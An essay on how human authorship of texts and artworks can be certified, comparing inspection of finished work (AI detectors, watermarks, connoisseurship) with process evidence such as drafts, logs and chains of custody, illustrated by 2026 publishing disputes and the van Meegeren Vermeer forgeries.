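# Certifying human authorship and human oversight: inspecting the output or documenting the process

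## What a certificate of human work claims

A certificate of human work is a statement that a person, rather than a machine, made a particular text, picture or other work. The maker may sign it, or a school, publisher or trade body may vouch for the maker. A certificate of human oversight is a related statement that a person reviewed a machine's output and had the power to change or stop it. Both describe past events that may have left no trace in the finished work. People who buy, grade or publish work have wanted such assurances more often since AI systems began to write fluent prose and produce plausible pictures, but they disagree about how to support them. Some would inspect the finished work, while others want evidence gathered during the work itself.

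A dispute of this kind ended one novelist's contract in the summer of 2026. After a fourteen-way auction, Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan US, offered more than $2 million for a two-book deal that included *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a first crime novel by the graduate student Jerry Falade. At the end of July, Falade's own agents withdrew the book. Vanguard's *Nigerian author Jerry Falade loses $2m book deal over AI allegations* (2026) reports that they told publishers they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion". They wrote that they had asked Falade about AI during the submission process and had trusted his answer, but Falade says nobody asked him. He denies using AI to write the novel, though he has said he used it for research. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) points out that the agents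 never stated that AI wrote the book. Their complaint was that they could not establish how it came to be written, which is harder for an author to answer.

*You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) lists three reported complaints about the prose: too many "this, not that" sentences, off-kilter metaphors, and a flat style. Parts of Falade's account also reportedly changed at a meeting on 29 July. The agency has produced no drafts, version history or detector results. According to *The $2.5 Million Question* (erinniumata), Falade says he has time-stamped drafts and dated messages that show the book developing.

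The complaints about metaphors are an example of output inspection, which means judging how a thing was made from the finished thing alone, by eye, laboratory test or software. Falade's drafts and messages, if they are what he says they are, are process evidence, which means evidence that arose during the work, such as a witness, a recording, a log or dated drafts. Illingworth recommends that writers keep an "audit trail" of this sort, including one line for each session with an AI tool, giving the date, the tool, the request, and what the writer accepted and refused.

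A writer can have extensive evidence of their process and still fail to convince. In November 2026 Kathryn O'Connor Mertens reportedly lost her agent over her debut novel, *Wild Horse Country*, which had already sold in several countries. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she denies the allegation and cites drafts, handwritten notes and research. Her agent had seen much of this evidence. In a letter to colleagues, reproduced in a Substack post by Schmidt, the agent acknowledged eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, but still wrote of a "significant question-mark" over the novel. The detection program Pangram had flagged the text, though Schmidt notes that two other detectors had not. Eleven drafts are good evidence that a text grew in stages but weaker evidence of where each sentence came from, which may be why they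 did not settle the matter.

### Four claims that people run together

In *Who Wrote This?* (2026), Santiago Schnell, a mathematical scientist at the University of Michigan, separates four claims in an accusation of AI use: that a text resembles machine output, that it came from a machine, that a particular person used the machine, and that this person broke the rules. None follows logically from the one before. A certificate of human work makes four corresponding claims: that the text reads like a person's, that a person produced it, that the named person produced it, and that this person kept to the rules on permitted help.

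Resemblance is the easiest of these to establish, and people move from it to a claim about the source almost without noticing. *The serpent in the code* (Global Voices, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who works on AI, posted that "it looks like a 100% AI generated story" had won the Caribbean region of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The phrase combines a description of the prose with a claim about how it was produced. Inferring the source from the style takes some knowledge of how often people write that way in the same genre and under the same conditions, and even an ideal detector makes errors wherever human and machine prose overlap. Illingworth observes that each complaint about Falade's style also fits a large quantity of published human writing, some of it very good. A percentage does not establish the source by itself. Schnell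 imagines an instructor whose software returns "98% AI-generated" and asks whether the figure is the probability that a model wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, the share of sentences that look machine-made, or just a score rescaled to look like a probability.

Publishers respond to detector results very differently. A July 2026 article in the Atlantic, drawing on a paper by Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University that used the detector Pangram, reported hallmarks of AI use in the bestselling romance *Daggermouth*. The author denied using AI. According to To Vima, Simon & Schuster stood behind her and declined to draw conclusions from tools with known false positives, while Pangram's chief executive replied that several outside studies had confirmed the tool's accuracy. *Daggermouth* stayed on sale, although a detector result had helped to sink *Wild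 Horse Country*. Whatever the quality of a text, its source matters commercially because US copyright does not protect AI-generated text, so a publisher could in theory pay millions for a book that anyone may copy.

Even proof that a model wrote some of a book's pages would not establish who put them there. Hachette cancelled the US release of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 and withdrew the British edition. Readers had complained about the prose for months, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI discourse rages publishing has more questions than answers* (2026), and the New York Times had brought the publisher evidence of AI use. Ballard denies having used AI herself. University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) reports her explanation that an acquaintance she had hired to work on an earlier, self-published version used the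 AI tools. If she is right, an analysis of the text could correctly identify the machine's writing without showing what she did. Emails, marked-up files or the acquaintance's own account would be better evidence of her conduct.

The same gap is a problem for anyone issuing a certificate. A perfect AI detector would pass an essay written entirely by a classmate or a ghostwriter. Schnell therefore distinguishes attribution, which infers the likely source of a finished work, from authentication, which establishes that a particular work is connected to a particular person. Detectors offer attribution at best, but universities and publishers usually need authentication.

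Showing compliance with the rules takes a different kind of evidence, including evidence of what the rules were. Schnell notes that a student can be the undoubted author of an essay and still have used forbidden help, or can use a permitted grammar tool and remain the author in every sense. In publishing, the rules vary between agents. To Vima describes some who refuse to represent anyone who uses AI even for research, and others who prefer not to ask. The agent Emma Dries turned down a nonfiction writer who admitted using AI often, for inspiration but, the writer said, not for the writing itself. That writer already had several other offers of representation. The wording of a rule also matters. If Falade used AI only for research, as he says, he broke the strictest agents' rule. It is less clear whether he broke his own agents' rule, because they wrote of AI as a resource "in the writing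 or editorial process", and people can reasonably disagree about whether research is part of writing a novel.

Certifying that no machine helped at any point also takes more evidence than accusing someone of using one. One damning passage can be enough for an accusation, but the certificate has to cover the whole history of the work, including the hours that nobody recorded.

### One essay with three histories

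For much current writing, "Did a machine write it?" has no simple yes-or-no answer. A student, Ana, might hand in a 1,500-word essay arguing that her town should keep its public library open. She might have asked a model for an outline and then written every sentence herself. She might have worked out the points of the argument and their order, had a model turn them into prose, and changed only a few words. Or she might have drafted the essay alone and asked a model to correct the grammar, which it did by replacing some of her words.

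Is the essay AI-written? Schnell lists several definitions that an institution might adopt, and they sort Ana's three histories differently.

| The essay counts as AI-written if… | AI outline, human sentences | Human argument, AI draft | Human draft, AI grammar correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| any machine-produced words remain | No | Yes | Yes |
| most of the words came from a model | No | Yes | No |
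| a model wrote the first draft | No | Yes | No |
| the structure or main argument came from a model | Yes | No | No |

The rule that sounds strictest, no machine words at all, prohibits the grammar correction but allows the borrowed outline. The two middle rules give the same results here, but they would give different results if Ana rewrote every paragraph of the model's draft in her own words. Schnell mentions a further definition, that the writer could not have produced the work without AI. The table omits it because the answer depends on what Ana is capable of, which the histories don't show. Even a complete recording of her at work might not settle the question.

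Suppose all three essays came out as the same 1,500 words, which is unlikely but possible. Anyone who judges from the text alone must then give all three the same verdict. But every row of the table contains both a yes and a no, so whichever rule the school has chosen, the inspector gets at least one of the three cases wrong, even with better software.

Schnell puts the general point in a line of notation. Let *Z* be the complete history of how a document came about, which nobody outside observes in full, and let *X* be the finished text. A yes-or-no label *Y* comes from applying some rule *g* to the history:

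*Y* = *g*(*Z*)

A detector has to guess *Y* from *X* alone. Its accuracy is undefined until somebody chooses *g*. Whoever labelled the detector's training examples has already made such a choice, perhaps without much thought. If those examples were essays that people wrote entirely alone and essays that a model produced in one go, the detector may sort new essays of those two kinds almost perfectly, but that would be poor evidence of how well it handles Ana's outline.

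The rule also determines which records are worth keeping. A word processor's version history would help show whether Ana typed her sentences over several evenings, but it would miss an outline that she read in another window. A writer who learns the rule only after an accusation may find that the relevant evidence was never recorded. Writers in publishing face this risk now. "The standards around it don't exist right now," the agent Amanda Annis said in an article that To Vima carried.

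Schnell's own paper has a mixed history. Schnell posed the question and suggested the link to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person. The model GPT-5.6 Pro connected the problem to statistical decision theory, proposed early structures and titles, and generated parts of early drafts. Schnell then corrected errors, rewrote most sections, had a second model polish some of the language, and asked two models to criticise the result before submission. The paper probably counts as human under a rule about who wrote most of the final words, but almost certainly doesn't under a rule about any surviving machine contribution. Schnell argues that the question of who wrote it has an answer because someone recorded the history instead of inferring it from style. That is a fair point, but readers get only Schnell's summary of the sessions and have to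 trust it.

### Who owned it and who made it

The art market has long dealt with disputed authorship. Colby College's *Determining Authenticity & Detecting Forgeries* describes its three tools. In connoisseurship, a specialist who has spent years studying one painter's brushwork and paint handling judges whether a picture fits that painter's work. Laboratory tests use X-rays and infrared light to look beneath the surface, or analyse tiny samples to see whether the materials were available to the supposed artist. Provenance research uses inventories, wills, sales records, letters and photographs to trace where the object has been. Connoisseurship and laboratory tests are forms of output inspection because they rely on evidence in the object itself, while provenance research relies on documents outside it. All three can fail, because forgers have used old materials and forged documents.

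"Provenance" means different things in different trades. Art dealers use it mainly for the history of ownership. Schnell uses it for the history of production, and people who work with digital media use it for how a file was made and changed. Even a genuine and complete ownership record may not show who made a work. A bill of sale from a painter's studio is evidence that the picture left that studio, but an assistant may have painted it. An ownership record is not process evidence, because it usually begins when the work is finished.

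A chain of custody is stricter than a list of owners because it must record everyone who held or altered an item, without gaps, from its origin to the person checking it. In Falade's case, the doubt concerned everything before June, when one of his agents, Marc Gerald, first read the manuscript. The publishers received it from the agency, and those later steps were never in doubt. For *Shy Girl*, a full chain of custody would have been very useful, because Ballard's defence is that somebody else had the file and changed it. A record of each person who worked on the self-published version, with the text as they received it and as they returned it, could have confirmed or refuted her account without anyone judging the prose.

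## When the output no longer shows who made it

A record of who changed a manuscript takes effort to keep, while anyone can paste the finished text into a detector in a few seconds. People who ask writers for the record therefore owe them a reason why the text is not enough. The reason usually goes something like this:

1. A certificate of human work asserts a fact about how the work came to exist.
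2. The same finished work can come from a human history or from a machine one.
3. So inspecting a finished work cannot settle which history it had.
4. Evidence gathered during the work can settle it.
5. Therefore a certificate needs evidence gathered during the work.

Premise 1 only defines a certificate. Premise 4 is a large claim, and later sections test it against exams, writing logs and signed statements. The conclusion also assumes that no other kind of evidence would be enough, although an examiner can question a writer after the work is finished. Premises 2 and 3 concern only inspection, and the step between them is weaker than it looks.

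Premise 2 is true if it means only that either a person or a model could have written the text. A language model picks each word at random from weighted candidates, so there is very little English it could never produce, and a person can type anything. But one origin can still be far more likely than the other. Suppose a model is a million times more likely than a student to produce a certain essay. Even in a class where only one essay in a hundred came from a machine, a teacher who blamed the model in such cases would be wrong only about once in ten thousand times. Premise 3 follows from premise 2 only if human and machine work overlap a good deal.

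### The smallest possible error

Schnell calculates how much the overlap between human and machine text limits detection in a deliberately unrealistic setting. Every text comes from one of two random sources, one human and one machine, which supply equal numbers of texts. *H*(*x*) is the probability that the human source produces the text *x*, and *A*(*x*) is the probability that the machine source does. Schnell also assumes that the detector's designer knows both functions exactly, which no real designer does.

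The best rule is then to name whichever source gives the text the higher probability. The rule fails when the text really came from the less likely source. So each text *x* adds ½ × min{*H*(*x*), *A*(*x*)} to the average error, where min means the smaller of the two numbers and the ½ comes from the equal shares. Adding this up over all possible texts gives the least error that any detector can have:

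*R* = ½ Σ min{*H*(*x*), *A*(*x*)}

The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the gap between them, or min{*a*, *b*} = ½(*a* + *b* − |*a* − *b*|). The probabilities in each lottery add up to 1, so

Σ min{*H*(*x*), *A*(*x*)} = 1 − ½ Σ |*H*(*x*) − *A*(*x*)|

The quantity ½ Σ |*H*(*x*) − *A*(*x*)| is the total variation distance between the two lotteries, or TV. It runs from 0, when the lotteries are identical, to 1, when no text can come out of both. Putting it into the formula for *R* gives

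*R* = ½(1 − TV)

If TV is 0, the best detector does no better than a coin toss. Even if TV is 0.9, close to its maximum of 1, the best detector is wrong 5% of the time. An example with only three possible essays makes it easier to see where those errors come from.

| | Human lottery | Machine lottery | Best guess | Added to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 0.9 | 0 | human | 0 |
| Essay 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | toss a coin | 0.05 |
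| Essay 3 | 0 | 0.9 | machine | 0 |

Better software can bring a detector closer to the limit but not past it, because the limit comes from the overlap, not the program. In the table, though, all of the error falls on Essay 2, and an inspector who receives Essay 1 or Essay 3 knows its source for certain. Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general statement, because inspection may settle some cases even though overlap leaves others open. The zeros in the table are unrealistic, however. Schnell calls it an "audacious claim" that a person could not have written a given piece of ordinary prose, and without that claim the probability of machine origin can come very close to 1 but cannot reach it.

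Schnell points out that human prose varies with the writer and the occasion: a child sitting an exam, a novelist revising a draft and a researcher working in a foreign language write differently. Machine prose varies just as much, depending on the model, the prompt and any later revision. A detector for general use has to work for every plausible pairing of human and machine writing, including those where the person's prose is unusually close to the model's. Excellent results on one pairing are weak evidence of how well the detector will work on the others.

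### What a flag is worth

In the three-essay world, the detector flags 5% of human essays (its false-positive rate) and misses 5% of machine ones. A teacher looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is that the essay came from a machine. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all essays in the pile that came from a machine.

If 1% of 10,000 essays came from a machine, a detector that catches 95% of machine essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones will flag 95 of the 100 machine essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 95 of its 590 flags are right, or about 16%. If half of the essays came from a machine, the same detector produces 4,750 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 95% of its flags are right. Both examples are Schnell's and concern accusations. A certificate of human work would rely on the essays that the detector did not flag, and the error rate among those changes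 differently with the share of machine essays.

| Machine-made share of the pile | Chance that a flagged essay is machine-made | Chance that an unflagged essay is human |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% | 68% |

Passing a detector adds little to what a school could already assume if hardly any students use a machine to write their essays, and if nearly all of them do, about a third of the essays that pass are machine-written. Even that estimate is optimistic, because someone who wants a false certificate can run the text through the detector first and revise it until it passes.

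The 16% follows from an assumed false-positive rate of 5%, so it doesn't show how well current detectors perform. A detector that caught the same 95% of machine essays but flagged only one human essay in a thousand would give 95 correct flags and about ten false ones in the first pile, so about nine in ten flags would be correct. A very low false-positive rate therefore answers much of the base-rate objection to accusing people because a detector flagged their work. Designers can lower the rate by raising the score at which the detector flags a text, but it then misses more machine writing. A school that fears accusing honest students may well accept that trade-off, but it is a bad one for a certifier, because every machine text the detector misses can receive a false certificate.

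### Longer texts and reworded ones

A longer text can reduce the error. Suppose a habit of phrasing appears on 60% of a model's pages and 40% of a person's. With one page, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2, and the best guess is wrong 40% of the time. An inspector who has 25 pages and attributes them to the model if most show the habit is wrong about 15% of the time. With 101 pages, the error falls to about 2%. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), whose work Schnell summarises, study how many samples, or how long a text, a detector needs when such a difference persists.

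The arithmetic treats pages as independent draws, but real pages are not independent. A human author who has the habit probably has it throughout, in which case the hundredth page adds very little evidence to the first ten. Extra text never makes the best possible detector worse, but it may not bring its error close to zero.

Rewording machine text can reduce the difference that an inspector relies on. Sadasivan and colleagues, in experiments that Schnell also cites, found that paraphrasing can make machine text much harder to detect. If a paraphrase narrowed the gap in the example from 60% against 40% to 52% against 48%, an inspector with the same 101 pages would be wrong about a third of the time. So an inspector could easily identify a novel that a model wrote and nobody edited, but struggle with a reworded one of the same length.

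### Indistinguishable to whom?

People often state premise 2 as the claim that machine work has become indistinguishable from human work, without saying who is trying to tell them apart. That claim is about an ideal inspector, but software, trained readers and the general public all fall short of that ideal by different amounts.

The best-known evidence against detection software is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. Schnell reports that the average false-positive rate was 61.3%, with at least one detector flagging 89 of the 91 essays and all seven flagging 18. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average rate fell to 11.6%, so machine assistance made the essays look more human. They traced much of the problem to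 perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's words are to a language model. Machine prose tends to have low perplexity, and so does the prose of a careful person with a small vocabulary.

A year later, Jiang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They built detectors for essays from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, and reported that the detectors almost perfectly separated human essays from ChatGPT's, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers. Both findings can be right, because Liang's group tested general-purpose tools on writing that those tools handled badly, whereas Jiang's group trained and tested detectors on one standardised kind of essay.

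Detectors have also performed well under controlled conditions in more recent work. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, used two public GRE questions and six OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Each model wrote 200 essays per question. Hao compared these with 200 human essays, keeping back 100 of the human essays and 100 of each model's for testing. The detectors used perplexity, both for the whole essay and sentence by sentence. Hao scored them by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random machine essay as more machine-like than a random human one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Every detector scored highly on essays from the model that had supplied its training examples. This is good evidence that the two kinds of essay differed and that software could detect the difference. But the AUC does not measure how many honest students a school would accuse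 at a given setting, and 100 human test essays are too few to find out. A detector that wrongly flagged 3% of human essays would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 100.

Hao also warns that detectors built for older models often struggle with newer ones. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, is older than the GPT-5.6 that Schnell used for drafting.

NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) describes Pangram, a commercial detector, as widely considered the gold standard, and reports that most studies of it have found no false positives on non-native English writing. The 2023 result came before Pangram existed, so the 61.3% figure doesn't apply to it. If the later results hold up, Pangram is far better than the detector with a 5% false-positive rate in the worked example. How much better the studies can show it to be depends on how many human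 texts they included, since a detector that makes no errors on a few hundred essays could still have a false-positive rate of several in a thousand. The Authors Guild, the main professional body for American writers, still warns against accusing anyone on a detector's result alone.

Premise 3 therefore looks doubtful for a long text that a model wrote in one go and nobody revised. A good detector may settle that case about as reliably as most institutions settle other cases. Hao writes that the main methods work when a machine produced the whole essay with little or no human editing, but that no general method reliably identifies text in which a person has reworked a machine's draft. Ana's second essay, which combines her own argument with a model's sentences, belongs to the latter group if she edits it at all heavily.

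Standardised tests allow a partial solution, because examiners know the questions in advance. They can have models write a large pool of answers, perhaps 200 to each question, and look for overlaps with what a candidate hands in. Hao and a colleague built a program that does this, GPTCollider, and report promising results. The method does not help with a novel or an ordinary homework essay, because nobody can generate in advance everything a model might have written.

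The evidence on human judges is also mixed, and some of the most famous evidence is poor. In May 2026 an anonymous conceptual artist who posts on X as @SHL0MS uploaded a picture of water lilies with X's "Made with AI" label, said an AI had just generated it in the style of Claude Monet, and asked people to describe in detail what made it inferior to a real Monet. The picture was a crop from a real Monet, painted around 1915, that hangs in the Neue Pinakothek in Munich, as Lichtenberg reports in *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting* (2026).

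PetaPixel's *Someone Shared a Real Monet Painting as AI and Asked for Critiques* collects seventeen of the replies. One person complained that the reflections were just noise, whereas Monet "actually understood how light behaves on water". Another drew red lines over the picture to argue that it guided the eye badly. Some of the criticisms contradict each other. One critic called the background "egregiously vague" and another found too much detail; one thought a lily had too little contrast and another found the colours too contrasty. Many of the critics deleted their replies after the post spread.

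The replies are weak evidence that people cannot tell a Monet from an AI-generated picture. Readers were told that the picture was AI-made and asked only for its defects, so anyone who saw none had less reason to reply. No comparison group saw the same picture under its true label, and the choices did not include a real AI picture. The 6.7 million in Lichtenberg's title is almost certainly not the number of people who formed a judgment. The replies do show how readily people find reasons for a conclusion they have been given, which matters for anyone who reads a manuscript already knowing that a detector has flagged it.

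Two people were not fooled. The oil painter Kendric Tonn disagreed that the picture lacked depth and called it "a very credible Monet", though not a top-tier one. The art historian A.V. Marraccini recognised it as a detail of a late Monet from the brushwork, and named a painting in New York's Museum of Modern Art with similar strokes. Both had only a cropped image on a screen, with no paint or canvas that a laboratory could test. Two successes picked out afterwards don't give an error rate, but they are a reason to doubt that what is "indistinguishable" to most people is also indistinguishable to specialists.

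Simone Grassini and Mika Koivisto (2024), whom both Lichtenberg and PetaPixel quote, found that members of the general public could not consistently tell human artworks from AI ones. Participants tended to prefer the AI works, but gave lower ratings to works they believed were AI-made, whether or not they were. Image generators have improved since then, so the task has probably not become easier for untrained viewers.

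### Marking the machine's output

A developer can watermark a model's output by changing the model so that it adds a hidden statistical signal. The signal moves the distribution of machine output away from the human one, which raises TV in the formula.

A common watermarking method makes a model favour certain words. Suppose that a developer keeps a secret list of half the vocabulary, and that ordinary prose takes half its words from the list. The developer adjusts the model to prefer listed words slightly whenever several words would do, so that 70% of its words come from the list. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who has the list can count the listed words. In a 200-word passage, they would expect about 100 from a person and 140 from the model. Fewer than one human passage in 100 million would contain 140 or more by chance. Real schemes are more elaborate and usually change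 the list as the text goes along, but they rely on the same kind of counting.

This is still output inspection, since the checker needs only the text, and it is a fair objection to premise 3. A strong watermark can settle a single case for practical purposes, but only in one direction. Hao notes that a watermark is positive evidence that a cooperating company's model produced the text, while its absence does not show that a person did. The text could have come from a model without a watermark, including any open model whose users control how it runs, or somebody could have reworded watermarked text. If a paraphrase replaces half of the 200 words with words chosen without regard to the list, the expected count falls from 140 to 120, and about three human passages in a thousand reach that count by luck.

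A missing watermark is not enough to certify a work as human, because a machine could have produced it without leaving one. It would help if every developer watermarked its output, but Hao considers broad adoption unlikely.

### Two prizewinners and one detector

Two literary disputes in the autumn of 2026 involved both Pangram's results and other evidence. Thélyson Orélien's first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or die"), follows a Haitian refugee to Quebec. It won the Prix du Roman Fnac and was due to appear in translation in more than 20 countries. *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that in September an X account called "Balance ton Claude" cited Pangram in alleging that a machine had written excerpts of the book "almost entirely". The Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award, dropped the novel from contention.

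The Straits Times' *Canada publisher says novelist Thelyson Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026) describes the detector result that preceded the Goncourt's decision as a "100% probability" that the book contained computer-generated text. Like the 98% in Schnell's classroom example, this figure does not show how much of the text the detector marked.

Orélien denied that a machine had written any of it. He said he began the book in 2017 and finished a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019, years before ChatGPT. He and his Montreal publisher, Boréal, set out to assemble a detailed record of the writing, but he ended the effort after a few weeks. Boréal kept the novel on sale for the time being. In mid-October it said it could not independently verify the manuscript's history before 12 September 2025, when it received the text, according to Glorieux in *Quebec publishing house stands by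 author amid AI allegations* (2026).

Boréal then gathered the working versions of the novel and hired an outside party to analyse them. On 21 October it announced that the analysis had found traces of AI markers in the metadata of some documents. Metadata is information that a program stores in a file alongside the text, such as dates or the software used. The publisher ended its relationship with Orélien and said it would not reprint the book. Reuters' *Canadian publisher says Thelyson Orelien used AI to write award-winning book* (2026) quotes Boréal as saying that his assurance that he had never used AI tools was now "proven false".

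The metadata supports the detector's result to some extent, and people who distrust detectors should count it, because it is independent evidence of AI involvement in a book that Pangram had flagged. But it does not show what the AI did. The Canadian Press reports that Orélien had said he used AI for research. A marker in a file of notes would fit that account, but one in a chapter draft would be harder for him to explain. Boréal said it did not know the extent of the use and "will likely never have a definitive answer".

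A reliably dated copy of the 2019 draft would be far more informative than anything made public so far. No chatbot of that year could have written a publishable novel, so the copy would be close to proof that a person wrote every sentence it shares with the published book. Only the authorship of later changes would remain uncertain.

In the other dispute, the records contradicted the detector. Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing with his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, the Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged almost the whole story. Kundizeza denied using AI. The prize's investigators spent a month interviewing those involved and examining drafts and document timestamps. They established that he had spent 27 hours on the story, and he kept the award, NPR reports.

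The Atlantic defended its article by pointing out that the same detector, Pangram, had rated all 25 previous winners of the prize as entirely human. This is a sensible control because it counts against the idea that Pangram mistakes prizewinning African fiction for machine prose, but the sample is small. A detector that wrongly flagged 11% of such stories would still rate 25 in a row as human about one time in twenty.

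False accusations also depend on which texts people choose to check. If journalists and readers check 2,000 human-written stories with a detector whose false-positive rate is one in a thousand, they should expect about two false flags, and the public will hear only about those two. NPR notes that the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were all nonwhite, and Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, calls the pattern racism. The pattern could arise even if Pangram treated every text alike, because authors whose work people check more often will collect more false flags.

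Kundizeza says that some people still accept the Pangram score. The 27 hours of recorded work do not fully answer them, since a person can also spend many hours revising a machine's draft. The successive drafts are better evidence than the total hours because they can show how the sentences first appeared and how they later changed.

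## What experts and laboratories could read from a painting

The drafts that helped Kundizeza were separate documents, so a reader with only the finished story could not have known what they contained. A painting retains more evidence of how it was made, including the age of its canvas, the chemical make-up of its paint, and sometimes an earlier picture beneath the surface, which X-rays can detect. Inspection should therefore work much better on paintings than on prose. The best-known test of this is the case of Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who sold fake Vermeers between 1937 and 1943. Leading experts accepted his pictures, and chemists found plenty of evidence against them only after he had confessed.

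### How the false Vermeers passed

Johannes Vermeer worked in Delft in the seventeenth century, and scholars now accept only about 35 paintings as his. In 1937 a lawyer who claimed to act for a Dutch family estate showed a large canvas, *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, to Abraham Bredius, an 83-year-old art historian who had studied Vermeer for much of his life. In a Burlington Magazine article quoted on the website Essential Vermeer, Bredius wrote that he was inclined to call the picture Vermeer's masterpiece, "quite different from all his other paintings and yet every inch a Vermeer". Few colleagues expressed doubts, because the art world accepted his opinion without question and had nicknamed him "the Pope". Donors including Bredius bought the picture for the Boijmans museum in Rotterdam for at least 520,000 guilders.

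Bredius's sentence leaves little use for a connoisseur's comparison of a picture with the known Vermeers. If similarities count as evidence that Vermeer painted it, and differences count as discoveries about Vermeer, nothing on the canvas can count as evidence against the attribution.

Bredius had a reason to tolerate differences. He believed that Italian painting had influenced Vermeer, and scholars had long suspected that Vermeer visited Italy. Van Meegeren knew this, so he gave *Emmaus* a biblical subject and based its composition on Caravaggio to make it look like an early, Italian-influenced Vermeer that would fit the theory. He had begun with domestic interiors, Vermeer's usual subject, but anyone could compare those with the ones in museums, while Vermeer left very few religious paintings for comparison.

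The comparison pictures were unreliable too. Some paintings accepted as Vermeers were by other artists, so experts who studied them learned his manner partly from other painters' work. Six of the fifteen paintings at a 1935 Vermeer exhibition in Rotterdam were not by Vermeer. The art historian A.B. de Vries listed 43 Vermeers in 1939 but cut the list to 35 in 1948, after the scandal, because he now felt he had to remove every doubtful work.

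Van Meegeren also spent four years working out how to make new paint look old. Oil paint takes about 50 years to harden fully, and a simple solvent test will expose soft paint. He started from a genuine seventeenth-century picture and rubbed most of it away with pumice and water, taking care to keep the network of cracks. According to the University of Bristol's *The Hans Van Meegeren Forgeries*, he then ground his pigments in oil of lilacs, mixed them with the synthetic resin phenol-formaldehyde (Bakelite), and baked the painting for several hours at more than 100°C. The resin set as hard as very old oil. Denis Dutton writes in *Artistic Crimes* that Van Meegeren even used only badger-hair brushes, in case a modern bristle stuck in the paint and exposed the forgery.

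Nobody could trace the pictures' earlier owners, so Van Meegeren invented some. According to Grøn's *Den falske Vermeer*, a Danish teaching text, he said the pictures came from the collection of a rich Dutch family, part of which had passed to a woman living in Italy. He said he could not name her because the Fascist government did not allow valuable art to leave the country. The art world accepted this as well.

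### What the chemists found after the confession

Investigators traced a "Vermeer" in Hermann Göring's collection to van Meegeren, and the Dutch authorities arrested him in May 1945 for selling a national treasure to the enemy. He said he had painted it himself, along with *Emmaus* and several others. Many people assumed he was lying to escape a charge of treason, and some still thought so even after he painted another "Vermeer" under guard. The court therefore appointed an international committee under the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans to test the paintings. During the tests, *Time* remarked that some of the experts running them had earlier vouched for the pictures.

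Coremans's team examined about a dozen paintings and the materials left in van Meegeren's studio. According to the University of Bristol, they found traces of phenol-formaldehyde resin in all the paint. Chemists discovered this resin only at the end of the nineteenth century, so Vermeer could not have used it. A defender could not easily blame a later restorer for the resin in *Emmaus*, because Bredius had praised the painting for never having been restored.

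Two of the paintings, though not *Emmaus*, also contained cobalt blue, an artificial pigment first manufactured in the nineteenth century. The Art Newspaper reports that van Meegeren painted Christ's robe in *Emmaus* with natural ultramarine, the expensive blue that painters of Vermeer's time made from lapis lazuli. He later became careless, and the picture he sold to Göring contains cobalt blue. The police also had some evidence from outside the paintings. The London firm Winsor & Newton normally sold an ounce or two of natural ultramarine a year, but between February and May 1931 it filled four orders totaling almost twelve ounces. Van Meegeren admitted to buying four ounces.

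X-rays revealed remains of older pictures underneath, but this alone proves little, because painters of every period have reused canvases. The cracks were stronger evidence. RKD Studies' *Forgeries of Vermeer paintings*, from the Dutch institute for art history, explains that in a genuine Old Master the cracks on the surface match those in the X-ray. The confiscated pictures had many more cracks on the surface than in the X-ray, which makes sense if some ran only through the new paint. Van Meegeren had carefully preserved the cracks in the old layers, and comparing them with the surface helped to expose the ones he had added.

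All of this shows that the pictures were modern, but not who painted them. For *Emmaus*, the best evidence of who painted it was a strip that Van Meegeren had cut from the old canvas before he started and then kept. Investigators matched the strip to the painting. That is authentication in Schnell's sense, but it depended on an offcut that nobody could have found by studying the picture.

Van Meegeren had told the authorities how he aged his paint before he stopped co-operating, so the chemists were checking a recipe they already had. No one knows how long the resin would have gone unnoticed otherwise.

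Once chemists knew van Meegeren's recipe, they could use it to check his own statements. The Courtauld Institute in London owns a *Procuress* in the style of Dirck van Baburen, whose picture of that name hangs in the background of some of Vermeer's interiors. *Fakes after Han van Meegeren* quotes van Meegeren's 1945 statement that his former wife had bought such a painting from an antique dealer in Nice. The Rijksmuseum's scientists have since found phenol-formaldehyde in the Courtauld picture, and the site concludes that van Meegeren painted it himself in about 1938. This test of the finished painting suggests that he was still lying about one of his forgeries after confessing to being a forger.

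### A clock in white lead

A court sentenced van Meegeren to a year in prison in November 1947, but he died at the end of December, before he could serve it. Some people still believed *Emmaus* was genuine, because his other forgeries were so much worse that they thought the same man could not have painted it. The committee answered that he had worked on *Emmaus* with a determination he later lost, which may be true but is hard to test. Two decades later, the chemist Bernard Keisch and his colleagues in Pittsburgh provided a better answer when they found a way to tell old white lead from new.

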